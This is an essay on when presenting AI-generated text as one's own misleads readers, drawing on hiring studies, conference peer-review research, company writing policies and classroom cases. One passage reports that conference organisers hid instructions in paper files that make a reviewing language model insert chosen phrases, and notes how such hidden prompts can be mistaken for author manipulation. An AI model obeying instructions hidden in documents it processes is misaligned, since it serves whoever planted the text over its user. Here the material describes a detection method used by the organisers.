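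The software developer Johanna Larsson goes further in *The social contract of writing*, where she says that generated text breaks the contract even when it is correct and well researched, because the author put in less effort than the reader had a right to expect. This is an objection about fairness, and Cantrill's reason does not support it. If the sender understands every sentence, a reader who perseveres gets what she was counting on, however little time the writing took.

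Oxide makes an exception for what it calls operational writing, such as system documentation, where readers expect correctness and care little about authorship. Someone following installation instructions needs to know that a competent person checked the steps, but doesn't need to know whether anyone struggled to phrase them.

### Job applications as a test

If writing is a weaker signal when it takes less effort to produce, the effect should show in hiring, where employers read many applications from strangers trying to impress them. Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested this in *Making Talk Cheap* with data from Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a brief proposal and a price. Their data covered 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs, which had budgets of $30 to $250 and were posted between January 2021 and July 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT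 midway through this period, and in April 2023 Freelancer.com added its own AI tool, which writes a proposal from the job description and the worker's profile. The researchers could see who had used the tool, but employers could not.

To measure how well each proposal suited the job, Galdin and Silbert had an LLM mark it from 0 to 2 on nine criteria. Five, which counted double, were about tailoring, such as whether the worker had clearly read the job post and understood the task. The other four covered qualities that a worker could put in any application, such as clear English. A proposal scored zero for tailoring if the worker had copied it almost word for word from another of their own. The researchers also estimated effort from how long workers took to apply after opening the job post.

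Galdin and Silbert found that, before ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as bidding $25.67 less, when the average bid was about $150. When workers spent longer than usual on an application, they tended to tailor it better. Among workers who were hired, those with better-tailored proposals were also more likely to finish the job and earn five stars. This link weakened by about 41% when Galdin and Silbert accounted for the time each worker had spent on the application, which suggests that employers were partly using tailoring to judge how much care a worker would take.

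By the spring and summer of 2024, the value of a better proposal had fallen from $25.67 to $14.85. Proposals written with the website's AI tool scored 11.88 out of 18 on average, compared with 5.16 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Among the AI-written proposals, those that took longest scored lower. The time a worker spent on a proposal still predicted a five-star result, but a high score no longer did, so employers could no longer recognise careful workers from their proposals.

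Employers lost interest because they could no longer learn much about the workers from the differences between proposals, even though the scores varied more than before.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated what would happen if proposals carried no information. They built a mathematical model of the market before ChatGPT, estimated each worker's ability and costs, and removed the proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to have higher costs, so they were hired less often when employers chose mainly on price. Average wages fell by 5%. Employers gained slightly, because lower wages made up for weaker workers, and the total benefit to workers and employers fell by only 1%.

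These simulated figures are less certain than the measured ones because the model estimates workers' ability from their prices and effort, without a direct test. It assumes that able workers find it easier to put effort into an application. Employers in the real market were still willing to pay $14.85 for a better proposal in 2024, so the signal had not disappeared completely.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) looked more closely at the months around the launch of the website's tool, using about 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs. Only workers on certain paid plans could use the tool, so the researchers could compare them with workers who had no access. They measured tailoring by how closely the important words in a letter matched those in the job post. Using the tool raised this score by 1.31 standard deviations. Access to it helped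 workers who had previously written generic letters more than those who already tailored them well, as one would expect if AI narrows the difference in how much effort good and bad applicants need to write a tailored letter.

Employers responded within a month. A well-tailored letter's advantage in getting a reply fell by 52%. It fell by 51% among employers who had hired on the site before, but by only 28.5% among those who hadn't. Workers sent more than three quarters of the tool's letters within a minute of clicking the button.

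The advantage also fell by 36% for letters written without the tool. Some of those workers may have used ChatGPT, which the researchers could not observe. But the result fits the apology example, in which people who write their own letters lose credibility because readers can't tell them apart from people who don't.

Cui and colleagues found no change in wages, the share of jobs that employers filled, or the number of jobs that workers completed. These findings are consistent with the simulation, because the same number of jobs can go to different people. But they suggest that employers coped reasonably well, at least over the first few months.

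### How good was the old signal?

Even before ChatGPT, effort was an imperfect guide to a worker's ability. Galdin and Silbert estimate a correlation of 0.55 between the quality of a proposal and the worker's ability, so proposals accounted for about 30% of the variation in ability. Half of the workers also put in little effort, taking less than 45 seconds to read the job post and apply.

Readers have also relied on crude cues, such as long sentences and long words. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) used sentence length and syllables per word to score the complexity of scientific papers posted online before peer review. Among papers from 2023 onwards that showed no sign of LLM use, those with more complex prose were more likely to appear in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024, but among LLM-assisted papers they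 were less likely to. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. The detection method probably missed authors who edited a model's text heavily, so the LLM-assisted group may contain more than its share of careless authors.

Fluent writers also had an unfair advantage, because readers who judged researchers by their prose were partly judging their English. Kusumegi and colleagues found that after researchers started using LLMs, those with Asian names at Asian institutions posted between 43% and 89% more papers, depending on the archive. For researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, the increase was 24% to 46%. Names are a rough guide to someone's first language, but the gap suggests that writing in English had been holding many scientists back.

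*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) shows mathematically that AI makes novices' and experts' pitches harder to tell apart if it helps novices more, but easier if it helps experts much more. Suppose success is worth 10 units of effort. A convincing pitch in English takes a novice 12 units and an expert with poor English 11, so neither writes one. If AI reduces the expert's effort to 4, because she already knows what to say, but the novice's only to 11, only the expert will write a pitch, and it becomes a sign of expertise.

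The researchers then ran experiments in which job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with and without ChatGPT, and employers and investors judged their expertise. Access to ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors by 4% to 9% overall. But when the writers came from non-English-speaking countries, ChatGPT helped experts more than non-experts, and the evaluators' judgments were more accurate.

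An earlier experiment also suggests that much of the value of good writing is clarity. In *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (2023), Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton gave a tool that mainly corrected spelling and grammar to a randomly chosen group from nearly half a million jobseekers. Employers hired more of the people who got the tool and, as Cui and colleagues report, were no less satisfied with them. If good spelling had mainly been a sign of ability, the tool should have led employers to hire people who disappointed them.

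This is compatible with the Freelancer.com results. Before ChatGPT, employers there paid for tailoring, but Galdin and Silbert found no clear sign that they paid for good English or the other general qualities. Generating a whole proposal makes it look as if the worker read the job post carefully, which correcting his spelling doesn't do. Similarly, *Labor market signals* (2026) reports field experiments where LLMs improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, without winning them more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters cared little about.

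Galdin and Silbert add that writing that takes little effort does the most harm when the sender wants to persuade. An employer describing a job, by contrast, has good reason to be accurate, because a misleading description attracts the wrong applicants. If an LLM helps her describe the job more fully, both she and the applicants benefit.

### What can replace prose

When employers stop trusting the writing, they can look at other evidence. Cui and colleagues found that a worker's reputation score on the website, which summarises past jobs and reviews, counted 22% more in deciding who got a reply. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the value of a one-standard-deviation increase in reputation score rose from about $28 to $46. In *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, from the Tuck School of Business, Galdin suggests live conversations and tests, or hiring somebody for the first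 10% of a job as a trial.

A conversation can be better evidence of understanding than an essay, because the listener chooses the questions. It can also replace a written apology. For example, a friend who left you at the hospital can come round, and you can ask him why he didn't ring.

These replacements have drawbacks, though. Cowgill and colleagues found that when senders could use ChatGPT, evaluators wanted 6% to 9% more of the expensive kinds of evidence, such as background checks. A track record is easy to check, but newcomers don't have one. According to Galdin and Silbert's model, the information on workers' profiles explained only about 3% of the differences in their ability. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that journal editors will fall back on authors' reputations and universities, which would undo much of the benefit LLMs have had for scientists outside the English-speaking world.

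Wojtowicz and DeDeo accept that some costly signals are wasteful and that people may be better off without them. Spence had already noted that a signal can do society more harm than good, as when people spend years on a degree just to prove they could get it. Whether losing a signal is good depends on what replaces it. Wojtowicz and DeDeo give the example of a student in a country without reliable qualifications, who could once win a professor's attention with a thoughtful email. The student can ask for a video call instead, but the professor would need half an hour to learn what she used to learn from a good email in two minutes.

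## When is a reader actually misled?

Suppose a passenger reads a notice about her delayed train and imagines a railway clerk typing it. If a chatbot wrote the notice, she is mistaken, but she will wait for the same train, so the mistake does her no harm. A generated text misleads a reader about its sender in a way that matters when four things are true:

1. The presentation invites a belief about the sender.
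2. The reader reasonably forms that belief.
3. The belief is false.
4. The belief makes a difference to what the reader does or feels.

The pasted reply about moving the team's files can easily meet all four conditions. When you send "I think we should wait until June" under your name, you invite your colleague to believe that you have considered her plan, and she has no reason to doubt it. You haven't considered it, and she puts off the move because she thinks you have. You would not have invited that belief if you had introduced the text as ChatGPT's answer, and it would have been true if you had already thought the plan through and wanted to wait until June.

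People can mislead readers without meaning to, so the test does not depend on the sender's intent. The reader's belief must be reasonable, though, because a sender isn't responsible for everything a reader might infer from a phrase like "best wishes".

Senders often have to guess what will matter to a reader. In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, Sarah Newman of Harvard's metaLAB suggests imagining that you tell your partner you used AI to write your wedding vows. If you would be uncomfortable telling them, she advises against using it. This check is useful but imperfect. Someone with dyslexia may be ashamed of help that his partner wouldn't mind, and a thick-skinned person may feel no discomfort about something that would hurt his partner.

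### Five beliefs about the sender

When readers believe that somebody wrote a text, they may believe up to five further things about that person:

- They hold the view that the text expresses.
- They had the experiences it describes.
- They understand the matter.
- They gave it time and attention.
- They can write like this.

Any of these can be false while the others are true. Suppose a woman asks a pharmacist whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. The pharmacist has a model draft an answer, reads it, sees that it is right and sends it. The pharmacist agrees with every word and could easily answer a follow-up question about aspirin, but spent only a minute on the reply and did not choose the wording.

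The woman also asks her nephew, who knows nothing about medicine. He spends the evening prompting a chatbot, compares its answers with those of two other chatbots, and sends her a carefully written page. He gave the question far more attention than the pharmacist did, and he believes what he sent. But if his aunt asks a follow-up question about aspirin, he won't be able to answer it without going back to the chatbot.

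The nephew's page may mislead her about whose advice to rely on, while the pharmacist's reply won't. But the page gives her the right idea about who worries about her health. Whether a text misleads a reader therefore depends on what she wants to learn from it, and asking only whether a person wrote it or how long it took is too crude.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes reviewers who spent less time on their reviews but said they agreed with the content. The survey covered people who had reviewed papers for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) or overseen the reviewing. Of about 650 reviewers who had used an LLM, 76.3% said it had reduced the time they spent, and 82.6% said they stood behind all the substantive claims in their reviews. The second figure may be too high, because the answers are self-reported and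 the conference's top-rated reviewers were more likely than others to respond. The two answers are compatible, since a reviewer can save time by using an LLM and still agree with everything in the review.

One respondent did not feel that they completely owned their review, and another thought the LLM might have influenced their final judgment. If a model's argument persuades you, the view becomes yours, but a reader who wanted your independent opinion has not received it.

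### What readers expect from different kinds of writing

Oxide divides its employees' writing into three kinds, according to what readers expect.

Personal writing includes chat messages, emails and comments on a colleague's work. Employees may use an LLM to edit an email or help them think about a comment, but never to write the text. Public writing includes blog posts and press releases. An LLM must not write these either, and they must not look as if one did. Staff must therefore run them through Pangram's detector before publication and rework anything it flags. In operational writing, such as documentation, an LLM may generate the text if a person checks it and remains accountable for it.

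These rules fit the five beliefs fairly well. Someone who receives a personal email may form all five, while someone reading installation instructions mostly relies on somebody having understood the subject.

Oxide also has its rule for public writing because it fears that readers who suspect an LLM wrote the text will stop reading and start to doubt the writer. That is a good reason to avoid sounding like a chatbot, but it has little to do with whether the text misleads anyone. An engineer who naturally writes like a chatbot could fail Oxide's check with a blog post that is entirely her own.

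The type of document does not always determine what readers infer from it. Oxide counts a detailed response to a customer's request for proposals as operational writing. One customer might read the response only for prices and specifications, while another might also treat it as evidence that the company understood the request, as employers on Freelancer.com did with tailored applications before ChatGPT. If nobody at the company had read the request closely, the response could mislead the second customer even if it had no factual errors.

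### A condolence note and a dating profile

A widow reads a condolence note as a sign that somebody stopped to think about her and her husband, not for information. Scott Claessens, a researcher at the University of Bristol, told the Associated Press, in the same story on ABC News, that people want effort in their relationships because it shows that the other person is invested. If the sender typed one line into a chatbot and sent the result unread, he misleads the widow about how much attention he gave her, and this affects how she feels about him.

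But suppose he sat for an hour unable to find the words and then asked a chatbot for help. He gave her as much thought as she imagines, and she is wrong only about whether the wording is his, which she probably doesn't care about.

Details about the dead man need more care. If the sender told the model about the afternoon when the widow's husband taught him to prune apple trees, the memory is real even if the model phrased it. If the model added that "his laugh filled every room" and the sender left it in, the widow may treasure a detail that nobody remembers.

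Many senders seem to recognise the problem. Danielle Hass, a consumer behaviour researcher, asked people about imagined cases of using AI to write personal messages. She found that they felt guilty because it seemed dishonest and manipulative, and that earlier experience with AI did not lessen the guilt. This is evidence of what senders think they are doing, but not of what recipients believe.

On a dating app, the belief that the sender can write like this matters far more, because someone who reads a funny profile expects a funny person at dinner. ABC News' *AI chatbots hit the dating scene, becoming the lovelorn's modern-day Cyrano* (2026) compares chatbots to the character in a French play who supplies another man's romantic words. It quotes a dating coach who describes relying on a chatbot this way as "using a voice that isn't yours".

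Presenting AI-generated text as one's own doesn't always create a false impression. One woman in the article uses chatbots to start conversations because she finds that hard on apps, although she is comfortable talking to people in person. A match who meets her may find her as easy to talk to as the messages suggested, so the generated opening line could be a better guide to what she is like in person than the awkward one she would have written herself.

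Readers also disagree about what matters. Of the people interviewed, a 22-year-old student said she would not reply to someone she knew was sending AI-written messages. A 25-year-old saw the benefit of using AI for icebreakers, but would count later AI-written messages as a small red flag. A 27-year-old would much rather get an AI-written farewell than silence after a few dates. The same message could therefore mislead one recipient in a way that matters and give another no reason to complain, and a stranger on an app can't know which one he is writing to.

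### First-person claims in a forum post

Buck wrote a LessWrong essay with Claude Opus 4.1 about how religious communities might use AI to shut out the rest of the world. He gave the model a detailed outline, an older draft with a different structure, and one of his published essays as a style example. After a long exchange, he copied the result into a document and edited it substantially. He revealed the model's role only after people had read the essay. He said he had wanted to write faster and better, and believed he had followed the site's rules.

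Some readers were angry. One called it a prank that readers could not opt out of, and said they would probably leave the site if people kept posting LLM text without a label at the top. Others thought the author had done the hard part and left the "grunt work" to the model. Buck replied that he had come up with all the ideas, but that no earlier model could have turned them into prose nearly as well.

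By the test, readers of the essay were right about most of what they believed. Buck held the views, understood the argument and had put in real work. His remark about being online unsupervised as a teenager was his own and was already in his draft. But readers were wrong about who had composed most of the sentences. That made little difference to someone who only wanted to know what Buck thought. It mattered to the reader who avoids LLM prose for fear that it will make their own writing worse, because they would not have read the essay had they known.

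A false memory would be much more serious. Suppose a model had invented the remark about Buck's teenage years to make the argument more personal. A parent deciding how closely to watch a child's internet use might give the remark some weight because it seems to come from somebody who grew up that way and turned out well. She would be relying on an event that never happened, and she couldn't tell that from the text.

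Smaller additions, such as "in my experience" or "I used to believe the opposite", also make a claim more persuasive. A sender who checks only facts about the outside world may leave them in because they look like matters of style.

### Peer reviews

Before a scientific journal or conference accepts a paper, it asks other researchers to read and judge it. The paper's authors and the person who decides whether to accept it assume that each reviewer has read it and formed an opinion. ICML 2026 explicitly required reviewers to read the whole main text, whatever the rules on AI.

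Many reviewers now have a model write their reviews. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, November 2025) analysed the reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, another large machine-learning conference. Pangram's detector classed 15,899 of the reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated, and found some AI involvement in more than half. Pangram sells the detector, but false alarms are unlikely to explain the 21%, because the detector classed no human-written reviews from 2022 as fully AI-generated.

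A detector can't show whether the reviewer read the paper. A reviewer could study it for a day, write down a verdict and six rough points, and have a model turn them into paragraphs. Emi argues that many reviewers also let AI judge the paper, because reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores. If reviewers had used AI only to express their own opinions, he would expect the scores to be the same. But the scores may also differ because reviewers who use AI are more generous or get different papers.

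An experiment at ICML 2026 avoided that problem. The organisers randomly chose 10% of the papers whose authors would accept reviewers using LLMs for limited purposes, and gave them only reviewers who were forbidden to use LLMs. Kim and colleagues compared these papers with the rest of that group and found almost identical average scores, 3.31 and 3.32 respectively on a scale from 1 to 6. This is some evidence against Emi's explanation, but many reviewers ignored the rules. In a sample of reviews, Pangram classed 58.8% as human-written for the papers with the ban and 37.0% for the others, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect of AI on scores.

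ICLR (2026) treated generated wording and missing judgment as separate problems. The organisers ran two detectors on the reviews and told the area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of each paper, which reviews both had flagged as entirely generated. They left the area chairs to decide whether a flagged review was poor, because they did not want to penalise reviewers who had used an LLM for the writing but judged the paper reasonably.

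Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, report that 506 ICML reviewers who had agreed not to use LLMs submitted 795 reviews that showed signs of LLM use. The organisers had hidden instructions in each paper's file that would usually make a model given the file include two randomly chosen phrases in its review. They rejected 497 papers that these reviewers had submitted to the conference.

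Agarwal and colleagues said they were not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. For 29% of the main papers, the authors had insisted on reviewers who used no LLM. Those reviewers had explicitly agreed not to use one, so if one did, the authors were left with a false belief, however carefully the reviewer had read the paper. The trap probably caught only the most careless offenders. In Kim and colleagues' anonymous survey, which excluded the people caught, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using an LLM.

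The technique has also misled a reviewer. *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, from The Transmitter (2026), reports that the computer scientist Sören Auer found hidden instructions in a paper he was reviewing for the NeurIPS conference. He thought the authors had planted them to get a favourable review, and he initially rejected the paper. Then he found similar instructions in a second paper and learned that the organisers had put them there. Nobody had meant him to blame the authors, but his belief was reasonable, and it nearly harmed them even though it was false.

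A generated review can also be better than a human one. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. GPT-5.2 did better than the top-rated human reviewer of each paper on a combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, significant and well supported. An author who only wants to improve a manuscript may be better off with the model's review.

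The editor still has a reason to care who wrote the review, because secretly generated reviews, even good ones, can make her overestimate how many experts agree. If three reviewers independently object to the same experiment, she will reasonably take the objection much more seriously than if only one had raised it. But if two of them pasted in a model's review, those two may amount to a single opinion. In the same study, the criticisms of two AI reviewers overlapped by 21.0%, compared with 3.1% for two humans.

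Openly labelling AI-generated text avoids misleading readers about who wrote it. The AI conference AAAI ran a pilot for its 2026 meeting that supplied official AI reviews alongside human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes separate questionnaires for the two kinds. Authors could dislike an AI review or learn from it without mistaking it for a colleague's opinion.

### A software manual

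Someone who looks up how to restore a backup wants the right steps in the right order. She doesn't think about the author's feelings or prose style, so an AI-generated manual gives her no false belief that matters if an engineer has tested the steps. But she assumes that somebody has tested them, and if nobody has, she may lose her data by relying on them.

Manuals can also contain claims about their authors. Willison removes the design reasons that models invent for his documentation, and such reasons can do practical harm. Suppose a manual recommends at most 50 connections "because higher limits caused errors in our tests". An engineer who needs 80 will probably buy a second server. If the developer ran no tests and picked 50 at random, she has spent the money because of errors that never happened, though the limit itself may work well.

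### Lying, misleading and not caring

Lying is, roughly, asserting something you believe is false. People can also mislead each other using only true statements. If your manager asks whether you have read her report, and you opened it a second ago, the reply "I have it open in front of me" is true but misleading.

Most passing off works like this second case. A sender who signs a generated email has not said that he wrote it, and everything in it may be true. If the recipient asks "Did you write this yourself?" and he says yes, he is lying. Rules can also change what readers can infer from silence. ICLR required authors and reviewers to disclose any use of an LLM, so a reader who knew the rule could reasonably assume that a review without a disclosure involved no LLM use. She would have much less reason to assume this about an ordinary email without a disclosure.

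The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a third possibility in his essay *On Bullshit*. A liar has to keep track of the truth to steer people away from it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, so long as it serves his purpose. What he says may be true, but he still deceives people about what he is doing, because they think he is trying to get things right.

Frankfurt tells a story about the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. A friend who had just had her tonsils out told Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had been run over, and he replied in disgust that she didn't know what such a dog feels like. Frankfurt explains bullshit using Wittgenstein's complaint that she hadn't bothered to ask whether her description was accurate, though most people would forgive her.

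Frankfurt's idea fits a sender who pastes in text without reading it. Suppose a generated review opens with "I read this paper with great interest". If the reviewer only skimmed the abstract and knowingly leaves that sentence in, he is lying. If he never looks at the review, he can hardly believe that a sentence in it is false, so by the usual definition he isn't lying. This doesn't excuse him, because he has shown that he doesn't care what he tells the authors, whereas even a dishonest reviewer who wants to get a rival's paper rejected must read enough of it to find a plausible fault.

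Some people who rely on a model still care about the truth. The nephew who spent an evening comparing answers about ibuprofen cared a great deal about getting it right. His mistake was to present himself as someone who understood the answer. Some respondents to Kim and colleagues' survey objected to reviewers who decide on a verdict first and then use an LLM to find reasons for it. Even if such a reviewer reads every word, he is a bullshitter in Frankfurt's sense if he would accept any reasons that sounded good enough, because he doesn't care whether they are true.

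### When everyone expects AI

If people come to expect generated text, it may stop being reasonable to believe that the sender wrote it. This has already happened with spelling. Few readers now take a perfectly spelled email as evidence that the sender can spell, so a spellchecker misleads almost nobody. Readers may also stop taking a well-written message as evidence that the sender writes well. For now, experiments suggest that recipients seldom suspect AI in an ordinary message, so many can still be misled.

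Even a reader who knows exactly how common generated text is will misjudge individual senders. When all 100 offenders send an apology because AI has made writing easy, a reader who knows that 60 of them care will trust the other 40 too much and the 60 too little. Her judgment is right on average, and it would be odd to say that each of the 40 has deceived her.

Readers who expect AI use in general also can't tell from that what the AI did in a particular case. At ICML, reviewers under the more permissive rules could use an LLM to understand a paper, read about related work and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper, and submitting authors knew this. In the survey, 36.5% of these reviewers admitted at least one prohibited use, and 14.8% had asked an LLM to identify a paper's strengths or weaknesses. An author could expect a reviewer to have polished the English with AI and still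 wrongly believe that the criticisms were the reviewer's own.

Readers can stop inferring anything from elegant sentences and lose fairly little, but if they also stop believing reports such as "I took this drug for a year and it made me dizzy", the next patient loses a warning that skill with a chatbot could not replace. As long as people keep relying on such reports, an invented one can mislead them, even if they expect to see a lot of generated text.

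## How does it differ from using a textbook, a worksheet or a ghostwriter?

Teachers have long handed out material that other people wrote, and this seldom misleads anyone. But when a professor at Northeastern University in Boston posted lecture notes that ChatGPT had expanded, a student asked for her money back.

Hill (2025), in *The professors are using ChatGPT, and some students aren’t happy about it*, reports that Ella Stapleton, then in her final year, was reading notes on models of leadership when she found an instruction to ChatGPT in them: "expand on all areas. Be more detailed and specific." The course slides contained misspellings, distorted text and pictures of office workers with extra body parts. The syllabus treated unauthorised use of AI as academic dishonesty. Stapleton complained formally about the undisclosed AI use and other aspects of the professor's teaching, and asked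 for a refund of her tuition for the course, more than $8,000. In May, the day after her graduation ceremony, business school officials told her she would not get it.

The professor, Rick Arrowood, had taught for nearly two decades when he uploaded his own class files to ChatGPT and two other AI tools to "give them a fresh look". The new versions looked great at a glance, so he put them online for students, but he did not use them in class because he prefers discussion. He noticed the flaws only when university officials asked him about them. He now thinks professors should tell students when and how they use AI.

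Hill's newspaper, the *New York Times*, also contacted dozens of professors whose students had mentioned their AI use in online reviews. Most saw nothing wrong with generating notes and slides, which may be unsurprising, since they used AI themselves. Paul Shovlin, an English professor at Ohio University, agreed. He thinks generated slides are much the same as the lesson plans and case studies professors have long taken from publishers, as long as the professor edits them to reflect his own expertise. Arrowood had the expertise, but said he had not looked closely at the output.

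### Textbooks and worksheets

Suppose a chemistry teacher wants her class to practise balancing equations. She could set a page from a textbook or download a worksheet. She could also have a model generate a worksheet, and either check every question or print it unread.

| | Textbook | Downloaded worksheet | Generated and checked | Generated and unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do students know that teachers do this? | Yes | Mostly | More and more, but the practice is new | No, they expect her to have read it |
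| Does a named party answer for errors? | The author and publisher | Sometimes the website, otherwise the teacher | The teacher | The teacher, who doesn't know what it says |
| Has anyone checked it? | The author, an editor and earlier classes | Its author and usually the teacher | The teacher | Nobody |
| Does the teacher claim to have written it? | No | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| Did she promise her own attention? | Only in choosing it | Only in choosing it | In choosing and checking it, which she did | In choosing and checking it, which she didn't do |

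Authorship makes almost no difference for a worksheet. Teachers often hand out worksheets without naming the author, and this misleads no one, because students use them for practice, not to find out what the teacher thinks. A generated worksheet that the teacher has checked may therefore be no different from one found online, and it may suit the class better. One rural teacher in Farooq and colleagues' study of AI use in Punjab adapted generated worksheets for students at different levels, and relied on Google's Gemini for text in Urdu.

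A teacher who hands out an AI-generated worksheet without reading it misleads students about whether anyone has checked it. Students assume that the questions have answers and cover what they need to learn, because a teacher normally has some reason to think so. Handing out a downloaded worksheet unread is careless too, but the person who wrote it probably worked through the questions.

A computer science teacher in the Punjab study generated a twelve-question exam paper and found that only three or four questions matched the textbook on which his students' exams would be based. He still generates tests, but he compares each one with the book. If he had handed out that paper unread, his students would have spent most of their time on material their exams wouldn't cover, even if every question made sense.

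Someone who doesn't know the subject can read every line of an AI-generated worksheet and still miss the mistakes. A science teacher in the same study tried twice to teach an unfamiliar topic with AI's help, and the lesson worked only after the teacher went back to the textbook.

Farooq and colleagues found that the teachers mostly gave the model work that they could check against an outside source, such as a textbook, syllabus or marking scheme. Of the nine teachers whose position on worksheets was clear, seven accepted an AI draft or something close to a finished worksheet. None accepted an AI draft of a lesson's learning objectives, which they used to judge the rest of the plan. The 13 teachers were describing their own habits and nobody observed them at work, but their reports fit Shovlin's condition fairly well.

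An accurate, honest worksheet can still make for a dull lesson. Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, in *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, randomly chose which teachers in a chain of Turkish schools would get an AI tool for preparing lessons. Students whose teachers had the tool were less intrinsically motivated by 0.11 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, adds that the trial followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students for ten weeks in 2025. Exam results did not change on average, but they fell among students whose teachers had been getting weaker results before the trial.

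Sungu suspects that strong teachers treated the output as a first draft while weak ones used it unedited, and that students missed their teachers' own style. The trial can't confirm either idea, because the researchers did not observe lessons or analyse the generated material. Teachers in the comparison group could also use other AI tools. If Sungu is right about style, even a carefully checked AI-generated worksheet may interest students less than one their teacher wrote. That would be a good reason for the teacher to rewrite it, but a textbook exercise could have the same drawback, and using either wouldn't mean she had misled anyone.

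### Feedback on a student's own work

Shovlin reacted very differently to another of Hill's cases. Marie, a 22-year-old student at Southern New Hampshire University, got an A for a three-page anthropology essay. In the space for comments, her professor had accidentally pasted an exchange with ChatGPT, which included the marking criteria and a request for "really nice feedback" to give her. Marie concluded that the professor had not read any of the essay. The professor told her that she did read her students' essays and used ChatGPT as a guide, which the university allowed. When a second professor also seemed to be using ChatGPT for feedback, Marie moved to another university.

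Shovlin, who had called it ridiculous to treat a professor as a monster for generating slides, said he was "not a big fan" of this. He thinks the value instructors add is their feedback, because it comes from someone who has read the student's words and been affected by them.

Unlike slides on leadership, which are for everyone in the class, comments on an essay are supposed to be one reader's response to one piece of work. The student mostly expects the professor's attention. The request for niceness made things worse, because a model told to be nice would probably praise a weak essay too, so Marie could learn little from the praise. She could still learn something from the A if the professor had read the essay and chosen the grade herself, but Marie couldn't tell from the pasted exchange whether that had happened.

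Many universities have teaching assistants mark essays, and students accept it. Glessmer (2025) summarises an experiment by Schilke and Reimann in which students trusted a teacher who admitted using AI to grade a test less than one who said nothing about it or one who had used an assistant. University of Arizona News' *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports a 16% fall in students' trust. Students therefore seem to object to more than the professor delegating the marking, perhaps because an assistant is still a person who has to read their answers.

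Morris and Maes (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Source*, tested whether learners work differently when they believe a person wrote their feedback. They gave 148 people an online tutorial on drawing pictures with code, and Claude Sonnet 4 commented on everyone's programs. They told some learners that the comments came from an AI and others that they came from a human teaching assistant. To make the comparison fair, they delayed the supposed assistant's comments and some of those labelled as AI by a minute. Learners who believed the assistant was real spent about 28% longer on each part of the tutorial than those who knew they were waiting for an AI. This result is suggestive at best, because it excludes everyone who doubted the assistant existed and did not meet the stricter threshold that Morris and Maes had set to account for testing several outcomes.

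Of the 50 people who were told their feedback came from a human assistant, 23 did not believe it. They wrote shorter and simpler programs than people who knew the feedback came from an AI. Morris and Maes had not planned this comparison in detail, and people who doubt what they are told may differ from others in unmeasured ways. But if the pattern holds in real classrooms, a teacher who passes off AI-generated feedback as her own will motivate the students who believe her and discourage those who don't. She could avoid that risk by labelling the feedback as AI-generated.

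Labelled AI feedback can be useful. FE News' *AI or Teacher Feedback* describes a 2025 survey in which 6,960 students at four Australian universities liked AI feedback for its convenience but trusted their teachers' feedback more.

Several government-school teachers in Farooq and colleagues' study would not let AI mark even quizzes that came with an answer key. They could easily have checked the result, but they thought their students expected to see the teacher's effort. Four of the five private-school teachers accepted substantial AI help with marking, compared with one of the six in government schools. Another teacher used AI to analyse marks question by question, but would not let a forecast based on marks decide the grade of a student who had been in hospital.

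The one student whom Farooq and colleagues interviewed didn't mind AI-generated wording in feedback if the teacher had read the work and applied the marking criteria. The student rejected feedback that a teacher had pasted without reading. One student's view is weak evidence, but the distinction suggests a more useful disclosure than "I used AI". A teacher could say that she had marked the essay against the criteria herself and rewritten two of the model's comments. Farooq and colleagues propose that software should draft such statements for teachers to confirm.

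The instructors interviewed for *Faculty Experience with Generative AI Integration into the Teaching and Learning Process* (2026) also thought it inappropriate to use AI for feedback. One of them stopped using online discussion boards after coming to suspect that students were using AI to write both their posts and their replies to each other.

### Deception, value for money and hypocrisy

Stapleton complained that the professor had not told students about the AI-generated notes, that the notes were not what she had paid for, and that he was doing what he forbade his students to do. Each complaint could be fair even if the other two were not.

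Students at the University of Staffordshire in England complained on similar grounds in 2025. Semafor's *UK college students raise concerns over AI-generated coursework* (2025) reports that slides for their coding course appeared to be AI-written, and that a synthetic voice narrated some of them. According to Digital Watch's *AI teaching leaves Staffordshire students frustrated*, the students noticed inconsistent language, suspicious file names and a voiceover whose accent changed abruptly. They raised it with staff, but the university reportedly kept the material. One student told his lecturer that students who handed in AI-generated work would be "kicked out of the uni".

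Deception can't have been the students' only complaint, because they were still unhappy after they worked out where the slides came from. They felt deprived of knowledge. Futurism's *Clown College* describes the course as a government-funded apprenticeship with 41 students, so their complaint about value was probably more about time than money.

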